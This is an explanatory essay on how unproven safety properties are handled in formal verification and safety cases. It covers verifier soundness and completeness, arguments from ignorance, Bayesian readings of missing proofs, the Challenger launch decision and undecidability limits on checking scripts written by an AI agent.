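# How to treat safety properties that have not been proved, in safety cases and formal verification

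## What it means for a safety property to be unproven

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For example, two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and an infusion pump must never exceed the prescribed dose. Engineers try to prove such a property or, failing that, to find a case that violates it. Calling the property unproven means only that the methods applied so far have neither proved nor refuted it. This happens often, and the reason may be a hard problem, a weak tool or too little time.

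Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case but cannot replace the safety case.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the requirements on a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and a program that runs forever satisfies it. "The program eventually stops" is a liveness property.

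Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of such sequences, the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ:

> when σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any infinite continuation β.

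A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can undo it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. No log, however long, can show that "the backup job eventually finishes" is false, because the job may finish tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "the backup job finishes within an hour", makes the requirement a safety property, and an hour's log is enough to show a violation. Many requirements mix safety and liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an engineer can always treat the two parts separately.

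Observing a running system can therefore disprove a safety property but not prove it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a logic that assigns a finite record one of three values: true if every continuation of the record satisfies the property, false if none does, and "?" otherwise. They interpret "?" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value. A log with no violations, however long, gets a "?" as long as the system could still do the bad thing.

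A company might use an AI agent to write scripts that a computer then runs, with the safety property that no script ever deletes the company's backups. One log entry showing that a script deleted a backup refutes the property, but a year of logs with no such deletion does not prove it, because the agent writes new scripts every day for tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

### Specification, model and assumptions

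Proving a safety property requires reasoning about every possible execution of the system. Formal verification does this using a specification, a model and a set of assumptions. The specification is the property written in mathematical language. The model is a mathematical description of the system, nearly always simpler than the system itself. The assumptions are whatever the proof takes for granted.

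Lamport's own example shows all three. A producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The specification is that n, the number of messages in the buffer, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The model consists of two flowcharts, whose steps may interleave in any order. One assumption is that reading or setting a shared variable is indivisible, so neither process can interrupt the other partway through such an operation. Lamport attaches a condition to each arrow of the flowcharts, then checks that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step by either process can break them. They therefore hold after any number of steps, which implies the bound on n. These few checks cover every possible execution, while exhaustive testing is impossible because there are too many orderings. But the result depends on the assumption about shared variables. Under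 a weaker one, the algorithm itself has to change and the proof gets more complicated.

Much larger proofs have similar limits. In a 2026 project by Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem, the AI model Claude proved that 239 entry points (places where a program calls into a library) in 123 open-source libraries cannot cause a crash under stated conditions. Claude derived the specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, and an independent tool checked the proofs. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, the guarantees cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. A program that uses one of these libraries on several threads may well be safe, but the proof does not cover it.

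### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a system satisfies a property. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the property. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and approves every system that satisfies the property. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete.

Suppose the company's scripting language has exactly one command that deletes backups, and a checker approves a script only if it does not contain that command. The checker is sound because it approves no script that could delete the backups, such as one that deletes them every Friday. It is incomplete because it also fails to approve some safe scripts, such as one that runs the command only if 1 is greater than 2. That script can never delete the backups, but its safety remains unproven. If the company instead ran each script for a minute and approved those that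 deleted nothing, the test would be complete, because every safe script would pass, but unsound, because the Friday script would also pass on any other day. A more sophisticated checker would detect that 1 is never greater than 2, but no checker can be both sound and complete for scripts in a general programming language. Logicians call this limit undecidability.

A verification method can be sound even though the software that implements it has a bug. The Linux kernel has a verifier that inspects small programs, called eBPF programs, before they run inside the kernel. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found a previously unknown bug in that verifier. Lean, a language for writing proofs, had a soundness failure in its own kernel, the core program that checks those proofs. In July 2026 the verification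 expert Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof gave no counterexample. Kumar then discovered that the same trick made Lean accept the statement "False", from which anything follows. Lean's kernel was missing a check, and the Lean team released a repair on the day it received the report, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026).

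One remedy is to use several checkers and verify the checkers themselves. When the Lean community examined a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, it ran the proof through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

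### Claims, argument and evidence

Safety cases grew out of investigations into disasters that the older approach, compliance with a standard, had failed to prevent (Rushby, 2010, *Formalism in Safety Cases*). Rushby observes that a standard also contains an argument, but an implicit one. Its drafters presumably had reasons for requiring certain tests and reviews, but did not write those reasons down. A safety case states such reasons explicitly for one specific system. AI developers have recently begun using safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes.

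A case consists of claims, an argument and evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, define claims as statements about the system or its surroundings, usually in ordinary language, and evidence as observations, measurements or experiments that justify some of the claims. The argument is the set of steps that lead from the evidence to a single top claim, each with a written justification. For the script-writing agent, the top claim might be that its scripts will not destroy the backups in the company's daily work. A lower claim would be that no approved script contains the deletion command, with the checker's output as evidence. The step from the lower claim to the top claim needs its own justification, which is that no other command can delete a backup. A reviewer who doubts this can record the doubt, called a defeater, against that step.

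A proof may support only a small part of such a case. Rushby works through Michael Holloway's example of a control system with three hazards. Formal verification eliminates one of them. For the other two, the case relies on fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it and estimates how probable they are. One of the two could be catastrophic, and the case sets its acceptable probability at one in a million per year.

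According to Rushby, a software fault always causes a failure when the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances have a probability, so the failure does too. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one use drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and situations that the system meets in use. Suppose a script runs once a day and deletes the backups only on 29 February. It violates the safety property, but its probability of failure on demand is only about 1 in 1,461, or 0.0007. A tester who tries it only on dates in March will estimate zero. Rushby says testing can measure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that test cases occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation.

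The 29 February script also shows how a safety property differs from a claim that a system is safe enough. The property is false if the failure happens even once. A safety case may claim less, for instance that the failure is rare and that the company can restore what it loses.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call a safety property unproven may have any of three questions in mind. The first is whether the system has the property, which depends on what the system does when it runs, whether or not anyone knows it. The second is whether the property follows from the model of the system. This is a mathematical question, and its answer holds even if the model represents the system poorly. The third is whether a particular proof or document establishes the property. A reviewer can find that argument inadequate without learning anything about the system itself.

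The answers can easily differ. If the model of a script records its commands but omits the conditions that guard them, the property does not follow from the model of the script with "if 1 is greater than 2", although the script has it. If the model treats the disk clean-up command as harmless, but on the real machine cleaning up a full disk deletes old backups, the property follows from the model although the system lacks it. A failed argument does not settle whether its conclusion is true, so the Collatz conjecture remained neither proved nor disproved after Kumar's proof collapsed.

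Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether a safety case's argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound, meaning that its premises are also true. (This is the logician's sense of "sound"; verifiers use the word in the sense given earlier.) Validity can be checked mechanically. Nobody can be certain that the premises are true, so Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask that the case be challenged so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

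A safety property is unproven when no argument tried so far has proved it. The system may still have the property, and it is often unclear whether the property follows from the model. Safety-case practitioners call a claim "unsupported", rather than "false", when its argument is unfinished or under challenge.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof alone does not complete a safety case. Rushby (2013) explains why in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*. Both formal verification and safety cases derive a conclusion from premises, but verification shows only that a given conclusion follows from given premises. A safety case must also justify that the premises are true of the actual system, and that the formal conclusion means in the world what its readers take it to mean. Rushby's example is a machine-checked version of the Ontological Argument, a formally correct proof that God exists. Most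 readers will question its premises rather than look for an error in the derivation.

The specification may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones as saying that, even in theory, one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification; mathematics cannot establish whether the specification is useful. Rushby traces all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft, as of 2013, to flawed system-level requirements or to mismatches between those and the software requirements. In the running example, "no script deletes a backup" permits a script that overwrites every backup with an empty file. Mathematicians also check that they have stated the right claim. Mint reports that, for the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community certified the statement as well as the proof.

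The code may not match the model. A running program depends on compilers, an operating system and hardware as well as the verified design, and proofs usually take some of these for granted. An Ethereum Foundation document on the verification of SP1, a virtual machine for RISC-V programs, lists the verifiers' assumptions: that Lean's kernel is correct, that the code was extracted correctly, and that they translated the official RISC-V specification faithfully. They also made less standard assumptions, including that memory is consistent and that the machinery for joining statements proved about separate components is correct.

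The environment may not behave as assumed. Rushby gives the example of fault-tolerant systems, which can be proved to survive component failures as long as the number and kind of failures stay within stated limits. Many such systems fail anyway because their components break in ways the designers did not foresee. Rushby still considers the proof useful because it forces the designers to state the limits precisely, so that someone can estimate how likely they are to be exceeded. For the agent, a comparable surprise would be another program on the same machine that deletes any backup a script labels obsolete. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes the general point that designers of verified applications cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them.

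Rushby proposes letting a machine check the overall structure of the safety case, with some steps resting explicitly on an expert's written judgement, rather than extending the proof to cover all of this, because most of what verification leaves out does not lend itself to formal analysis. This would remove most doubt about the reasoning and leave doubt about what people know of the system and its surroundings. Rushby expects completeness to be the hard part of what remains. It is easier to check the hazards on a list than to show that the list includes them all, and showing this is even harder for an agent whose tasks are not listed.

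Someone with an unproven property first establishes the claim's status and whether any method could decide it. Next, they find out why the tool gave no verdict and look for a nearby property that might be provable. They then record in the safety case what remains open, and estimate both how much confidence the argument deserves and how much risk is still consistent with a failure-free record. Before deciding whether to deploy, they check how much of this analysis still holds when nobody can list the inputs in advance.

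## Whether unproven means false

A safety property can hold even if nobody has proved it. The lack of a proof may still make the property less likely to hold, by an amount that depends on how likely a proof was to begin with. Whether to use the system is a separate question, and a reviewer can sensibly reject a system that is probably safe.

### The argument from ignorance

The argument from ignorance is the fallacy of concluding that a statement is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* lists both patterns, and people can apply both to the same unproven property. Suppose nobody has proved that an agent's scripts never delete the company's backups, and nobody has found a script that deletes them. Someone using the first pattern would conclude that a script will delete the backups, and someone using the second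 would conclude that none ever will. These conclusions contradict each other even though both premises are true.

Some arguments that look like this are good ones. If there are no bear tracks in fresh snow around a cabin, it is reasonable to conclude that no bear came by. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's explanation, which is that the good arguments have an extra premise:

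> If p were true, I would have evidence of it.
> I have no evidence of it.
> Therefore p is false.

The argument that a rejected script must be unsafe is valid, but it relies on the premise that the checker would have approved the script if it were safe. This premise is true of a complete verifier but not of the simple checker that rejects every script containing the deletion command. That checker also rejects the harmless script that runs the command only if 1 is greater than 2.

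### Closed and open worlds

Some computer programs assume that anything they cannot prove is false. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a program that reasons about the wiring of a house. The user tells it which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken, and the program concludes that all other switches are down and all other breakers work. This saves the user a lot of typing, and the conclusions are correct as long as the user has listed every switch that is up and every broken breaker.

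A program that makes the closed-world assumption treats any statement it cannot derive as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement could be true or false, because the program may be missing facts.

Programs usually apply the closed-world assumption through negation as failure. To establish "not p", the program tries to prove p, and if the attempt fails, it accepts "not p". In effect, it reads its rules as a full list of the ways in which something can be true. If the only rules for a are "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to bₙ, the program reads them together as

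> a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

so a is false when every b is false, and a statement with no rules at all is false automatically. Such conclusions are provisional. If the user later mentions that a breaker is broken, the program withdraws its conclusion that the breaker works, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never invalidates an old proof.

Negation as failure also requires the attempt to prove p to fail, which is different from not finishing. Given only the rule "p if p", a program that tries to prove p loops forever. artint.info points out that a sound procedure should then draw no conclusion, even if an observer can see that p will never be proved. A verifier that runs out of time has not finished either, so a timeout does not justify "not p" even under negation as failure.

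Classical negation is stricter. It asserts that p is false, and it needs its own proof. In 1991 the logicians Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz put both kinds of negation into one programming language, as Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, recounts. In that language "¬p" means that p is false, and "not p" means only that p is not known to be true. A well-behaved program answers a question about p with "yes" if it can derive p, "no" if it can derive ¬p, and "unknown" if it can derive neither. A programmer who wants the closed-world assumption for p has to write it down as a rule:

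> ¬p ← not p

The rule makes p false whenever there is no evidence that p is true. Writing the rule out lets the programmer adopt it for some statements and not others. The company in the running example can reasonably treat its register of approved scripts as complete, so a script missing from the register is not approved. But it has no such grounds for assuming that its list of ways to damage a backup is complete.

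*Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between classical negation and negation as failure with a bus at a railway crossing. The bus may cross if no train is approaching. With classical negation, it crosses only if the program can prove that no train is near, for instance from sensors that confirm the track is clear. With negation as failure, it crosses whenever the program cannot prove that a train is coming, including when the sensors are broken.

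Whether the closed-world assumption is cautious or reckless therefore depends on the statement to be proved. If the statement is "this script is safe", a program that makes the assumption rejects every script it cannot prove safe. If the statement is "a train is coming", the program concludes that no train is coming whenever it cannot prove that one is, and may let a bus cross the tracks as a train approaches.

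### True, false and unsupported

Safety cases also need a way to record "unknown". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim in a case one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if its evidence is weak or its argument is unfinished or challenged. Evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a test that reveals a failure, can make it false. When Bloomfield and colleagues translate a safety case into a logic program, they write nothing about an unsupported claim, so the program can derive neither the claim nor its negation. This corresponds to Gelfond and Lifschitz's "unknown".

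The three values also guard against the easy mistake of treating a claim as false when part of the case for it fails. Suppose the case argues that the backups are safe because no approved script contains the deletion command, and a reviewer then finds an approved script that does. The premise is false, but the backups may still be safe, perhaps because the company keeps them on disks that nobody can erase. The claim that they are safe therefore becomes unsupported. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

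What "unsupported" implies depends on how the top claim is worded, even when the system and the argument are the same. Bloomfield and colleagues compare two wordings. If "the system is safe" is unsupported, the developers have more work to do before they can say whether it is true or false. If the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an outsider should read "unsupported" as "false", because an unfinished argument does not establish its conclusion.

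If a regulator has to decide whether a developer has shown that a system is safe, and the safety argument turns out to have a gap, the regulator can truthfully say no. The developer can truthfully reply that nobody has found anything wrong with the system. Arguments about unproven properties often go wrong when people mistake these compatible statements for a disagreement.

### When a missing proof is evidence of danger

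So far the question has been what follows with certainty. A missing proof can also shift the odds. Let S mean that the system has the safety property, and N that an attempt to prove it ended without a proof. Write s for the probability of S before the attempt, and d for the chance that the attempt produces a proof if the system does have the property. If the method is sound, a system that lacks the property never gets a proof, so N is certain in that case. Bayes' theorem then gives

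> P(S | N) = P(N | S) · P(S) / P(N) = s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)]

In a group of 1,000 systems where s is 80%, 800 are safe, meaning that they have the property, and 200 are unsafe. The unsafe systems never get a proof. If a safe system gets one 90% of the time, 720 safe systems have a proof and 80 do not. Of the 280 systems without a proof, only 80 are safe, or about 29%. If a safe system gets a proof only 10% of the time, 720 of the 920 systems without a proof are safe, or about 78%.

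| Chance that a safe system gets a proof | Safe systems without a proof | Unsafe systems without a proof | Chance that a system without a proof is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 10% | 720 | 200 | 78% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 90% | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 0% |

A missing proof shows that a property is false only if the method is complete. If the method could never have proved the property, its failure is no evidence about whether the property is true.

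Stephens shows that failing to find evidence for a hypothesis counts against it if the evidence was more likely to turn up with the hypothesis true than with it false. This holds whatever the starting probability, as long as the hypothesis was not already certain. The condition fails if nobody looked. Someone who never goes outside will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear came, and a company that never tested a drug for side effects does not have even slight evidence that the drug has none. The condition also fails if something would have hidden the evidence. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, a verifier that cannot handle loops would give no proof for any program that contains one, safe or not.

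Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples of the fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The 10% row is also a weak argument, because the missing proof only lowers the probability from 80% to 78%.

When a safety property has not been proved, a reviewer needs to know whether anyone tried to prove it, and how often the same method succeeds on similar systems that do have the property. A success rate measured on short textbook programs will be too high for a large system, and will make the missing proof seem like stronger evidence of a problem than it is. The rate will also rise as proofs take less work to produce. More safe systems will then have proofs, and a system without one will look more suspicious.

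A second failed proof attempt is further evidence that a system is unsafe only if the second tool can prove some safe systems that the first cannot. Suppose two tools each prove half of all safe systems. After the first tool fails, 400 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones remain, so the chance of safety is 67%. If the second tool can prove half of the remaining safe systems, its failure lowers the chance to 50%. If both tools fail on the same safe systems, the chance stays at 67%.

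An unproven property is also one that nobody has refuted, and this counts in the system's favour. Let c be the chance that testing would have found a violation if the system lacks the property. The odds of safety are the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is not, and when neither a proof nor a violation turns up, they change as follows:

> odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − c)

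If a system has an 80% chance of being safe, the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1. If a proof attempt would succeed for 90% of safe systems, and testing would find a fault in 90% of unsafe ones, then finding neither a proof nor a fault leaves those odds unchanged. But testing can be much less likely to find a fault than it appears. Tests run only in March, for example, cannot catch a script that fails only on 29 February, so their finding no fault does nothing to offset the missing proof.

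### Refusing a system without believing it unsafe

Courts have to decide cases even when the evidence is incomplete. Tuzet (2015) argues that missing evidence in a trial can justify conclusions about what is plausibly true and about what the court should take as true. The second kind of conclusion comes from a presumption, a rule that settles the matter when evidence is lacking. A criminal court that acquits for lack of evidence has not found that the defendant is innocent.

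A safety reviewer can reason in the same way. A hospital that thinks an infusion pump has a 78% chance of never exceeding the prescribed dose can refuse to connect it to patients. It doesn't have to assume the pump is dangerous, because a 22% chance that it can overdose someone is reason enough to refuse. Conversely, a company that gives its agent only a 29% chance of never deleting a backup might still let it work on a machine that holds nothing of value.

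The decision can also be to seek more evidence, rather than a plain yes or no. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses computer scientist João Leite's example of a program for someone at a railway crossing. The person crosses if there is evidence that no train is coming, waits if there is evidence that one is, and listens if there is neither. For an unproven property, the equivalent of listening might be more tests, a different verifier or a restricted trial.

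Sometimes a decision about whether to use a system cannot wait for conclusive evidence. The burden of proof determines what happens in that case. If the developer bears it, an unproven system stays out of use, but if the critics bear it, the system goes into use until someone shows that it is dangerous.

The best reason for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that it removes an incentive to avoid looking for problems. If critics had to show that a system is dangerous, a developer would do better by leaving its problems undiscovered. Unlike an outside critic, the developer can also do something about the missing evidence, because they have the source code and test records and can redesign the system to make it easier to verify.

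A wrongly delayed system can still go into use later, but a wrongly approved one may permanently harm people who had no say in the decision. For some hazards, the first convincing evidence of danger is an accident. Some AI companies apply a similar principle when they require stronger safeguards for a model because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because they were worried about the O-rings that sealed the booster joints against hot gas. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and on that flight gas had leaked past the primary O-rings and left black soot in the grease behind them.

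The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructs the telephone conference that followed. The evidence was suggestive but limited. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the concern, he said he had no data to do so. When someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 °F, Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 °F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

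Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

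Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch, the opposite of what a flight review normally required. Lund likewise said that Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that evening it looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work and could not find one. He did not notice the change until days later.

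No new data on how cold affected the joints arrived during those thirty minutes. The managers did consider earlier tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed, but they still called the evidence inconclusive. Under the usual burden of proof, inconclusive evidence would have stopped the launch, but the burden had been reversed, so the launch could go ahead.

Nobody could have met the reversed burden of proving the launch unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held on the day. The claim that all the seals would fail was therefore false and could not have been proved. The engineers had reason to think the risk was higher, but that did not count as proof of failure. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, says much the same in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*: "It's impossible to prove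 that it's unsafe."

The burden of proof was only one of the problems. NASA's managers had some supporting evidence, including two tests at 30 °F in which an O-ring sealed, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Jerry Mason, the manager who told Lund to change hats, testified that NASA's reaction had little effect on his own thinking. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections.

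The Commission's own finding about a reversed burden of proof concerns a different hazard, the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because it could not predict where the ice would go. The Commission wrote that NASA appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe. It also called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and determined that the ice did not cause the accident. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss Boisjoly and Lund's testimony as hindsight, because another company faced the same demand over a different problem on the same launch.

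### What a strict burden costs

Placing the burden of proof on the developer can keep safe systems out of use, and how many depends on how often safe systems can get a proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a rule that only proved systems go into use always excludes the 200 unsafe ones. It also excludes 80 safe ones if 90% of safe systems get a proof, or 720 if only 10% do. In the 10% case, the rule is worth having only if an unsafe system does, on average, at least 3.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That is easy to believe for an infusion pump, but probably not for a program that sorts holiday photos.

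Rejecting a new system means keeping whatever it would have replaced, which may not have been proved safe either. If the company rejects the agent, its employees will keep writing the scripts themselves, and employees also delete backups by accident. A fair comparison would judge both by the same standard.

The more serious objection is that the developer may face a demand that nobody can meet. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) describes Walton's view that fallacious arguments from ignorance often involve a reversed burden of proof that is also hard to meet, especially when real evidence is difficult to find. This fits what happened to Thiokol's engineers. But a burden can be impossible to meet without being reversed. A developer who has to prove that an agent will never do harm, on any task anyone may give it, is not much better off than Boisjoly was.

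Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from how much they have to show. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, testified that he first told NASA that the company "could not 100 percent assure" a safe flight, and then quickly took out the percentage. He was right to remove it, because no shuttle would ever have flown if NASA had required complete certainty, and a warning that certainty is lacking applies equally to every launch. The useful part of Rockwell's warning was that the ice was outside the company's experience. Thiokol's engineers made the same kind of argument about the cold, and NASA could have met their proposed limit of 53 °F by waiting for warmer weather.

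The objections therefore apply more to impossible standards than to making the developer responsible for the evidence. A reviewer can leave that responsibility with the developer and still ask for something achievable, such as a proof for a limited set of tasks or a failure rate below a stated figure. To do that, the reviewer has to know whether any method could have met the original demand.

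## Properties that no method can settle in every case

A safety property may lack a proof because no general procedure exists for finding one. If scripts can run without a fixed limit on time or memory, no checker can correctly determine for every script whether it will ever delete the company's backups. Whether a particular script can be proved safe is a separate and often much easier question.

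### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. If someone had such a program, D, they could use it to write another program, G. G takes the code of any program p and uses D to predict whether p stops when it receives its own code as input. If D predicts that p stops, G runs forever. If D predicts that p runs forever, G stops. When G runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

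The same limit applies to the agent's scripts. Take any program M and input w, and think of "make M stop on w" as a puzzle that may have no solution. Then write this script:

1. Simulate M on w, without letting any of M's own commands take effect.
2. If the simulation stops, delete the backups.

The script is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A checker that gave the right verdict on every script would therefore solve the halting problem. To decide whether M stops on w, one would write the script, run the checker on it, and read "safe" as "M never stops". Since D cannot exist, neither can the checker. Pérez-Acle (2026) takes this translation, which logicians call a reduction, from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, and uses it in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* to find out what a gatekeeper can guarantee about programs written by an AI agent.

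### A short script whose safety is an open problem

The puzzle can be a well-known one. One of Pérez-Acle's examples, adapted to the backups, is a script that checks each even number from 4 upward and deletes the backups if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the script is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A programmer can understand every line of this short script without learning whether it is safe.

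Testing does not help much either, because a test can only catch a violation that happens before the test ends. Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program with limits from 10 steps to a million, and it passed every time. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

An open problem may still have a solution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis mentioned earlier appeared on 20 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the hypothesis is one of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. The safety of a script that searches for a counterexample to the hypothesis and deletes the backups if it finds one would have been unproven on 19 November and provable a day later, without any change to the script.

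### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that, like halting, every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable (Rice's theorem). A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X.

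The proof uses a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. Suppose this idle program has the property and some program q lacks it. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that silently simulates M on w and, if the simulation stops, then behaves like q. If M never stops, the new program behaves like the idle one and has the property. If M stops, it behaves like q and lacks the property. A method that could decide the property would therefore decide whether M stops on w. If the idle program lacks the property, the same argument works with a q that has it.

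Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how their code is written. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that a structural property, such as having a description with at most 100 states, is decidable. The property "the script does not contain the deletion command" is also decidable, so the simple checker always reaches a verdict. The checker avoids undecidability by testing a property of the text that implies the desired behaviour, but it rejects some safe scripts.

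Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only the output a program computes from each input, not actions such as deleting a file. Pérez-Acle proves a corresponding result for visible actions and shows which half of the problem is hard.

### Which claims evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one describing programs to allow and the other programs to refuse. Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a script deletes the backups could be the number of steps it takes to delete them, and the gatekeeper can check this by running the script for that many steps. The gatekeeper may read the code and may search for a certificate with no time limit.

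| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| The program's public output does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

Running a program long enough exposes any violation of the prohibition. But some safe scripts have no certificate, because otherwise the halting problem would be solvable. To decide whether M halts, one could simulate M while searching for a certificate that the script built from M is safe. Eventually either M would halt or the search would find a certificate.

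Confidentiality is harder. Suppose a script knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must publish the same report in both cases. A script that simulates M and then publishes the secret complies exactly when M never stops, so certificates cannot cover every compliant script. They cannot cover every leak either. Suppose a script publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first simulates M and publishes "0" only when the simulation stops. If M never stops, the second report stays empty, which reveals the secret, but someone comparing the reports cannot tell whether the second one is late or will never arrive. This result assumes Pérez-Acle's observer, who sees the content of the reports but not their timing. Someone with a clock would notice the delay.

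Likewise, no method can always prove that a script answers every request when it does, or disprove it when it does not. A script that answers request number n only if M has not stopped within n steps will answer every request exactly when M never stops. A script that simulates M before answering any request will leave every request unanswered exactly when M never stops.

Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover all the programs in a category only if some finite record of each program's behaviour is enough to show that it belongs there. A log entry recording a deleted backup is enough to show that a script is unsafe, but no finite log is enough to show that a script is safe.

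### A safe script for every checker to miss

No sound checker can approve every safe script, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a script that a given checker misses. For a checker A, the example is a script q that searches for a certificate with which A would approve q, and deletes the backups if it finds one. The script can refer to itself because, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can obtain its own code. If A approved q with some certificate, q would find that certificate and delete the backups, so A would have approved an unsafe script. Since A is sound, no such certificate exists. The search therefore never ends and q never deletes the backups, so q is a safe script that A does not approve.

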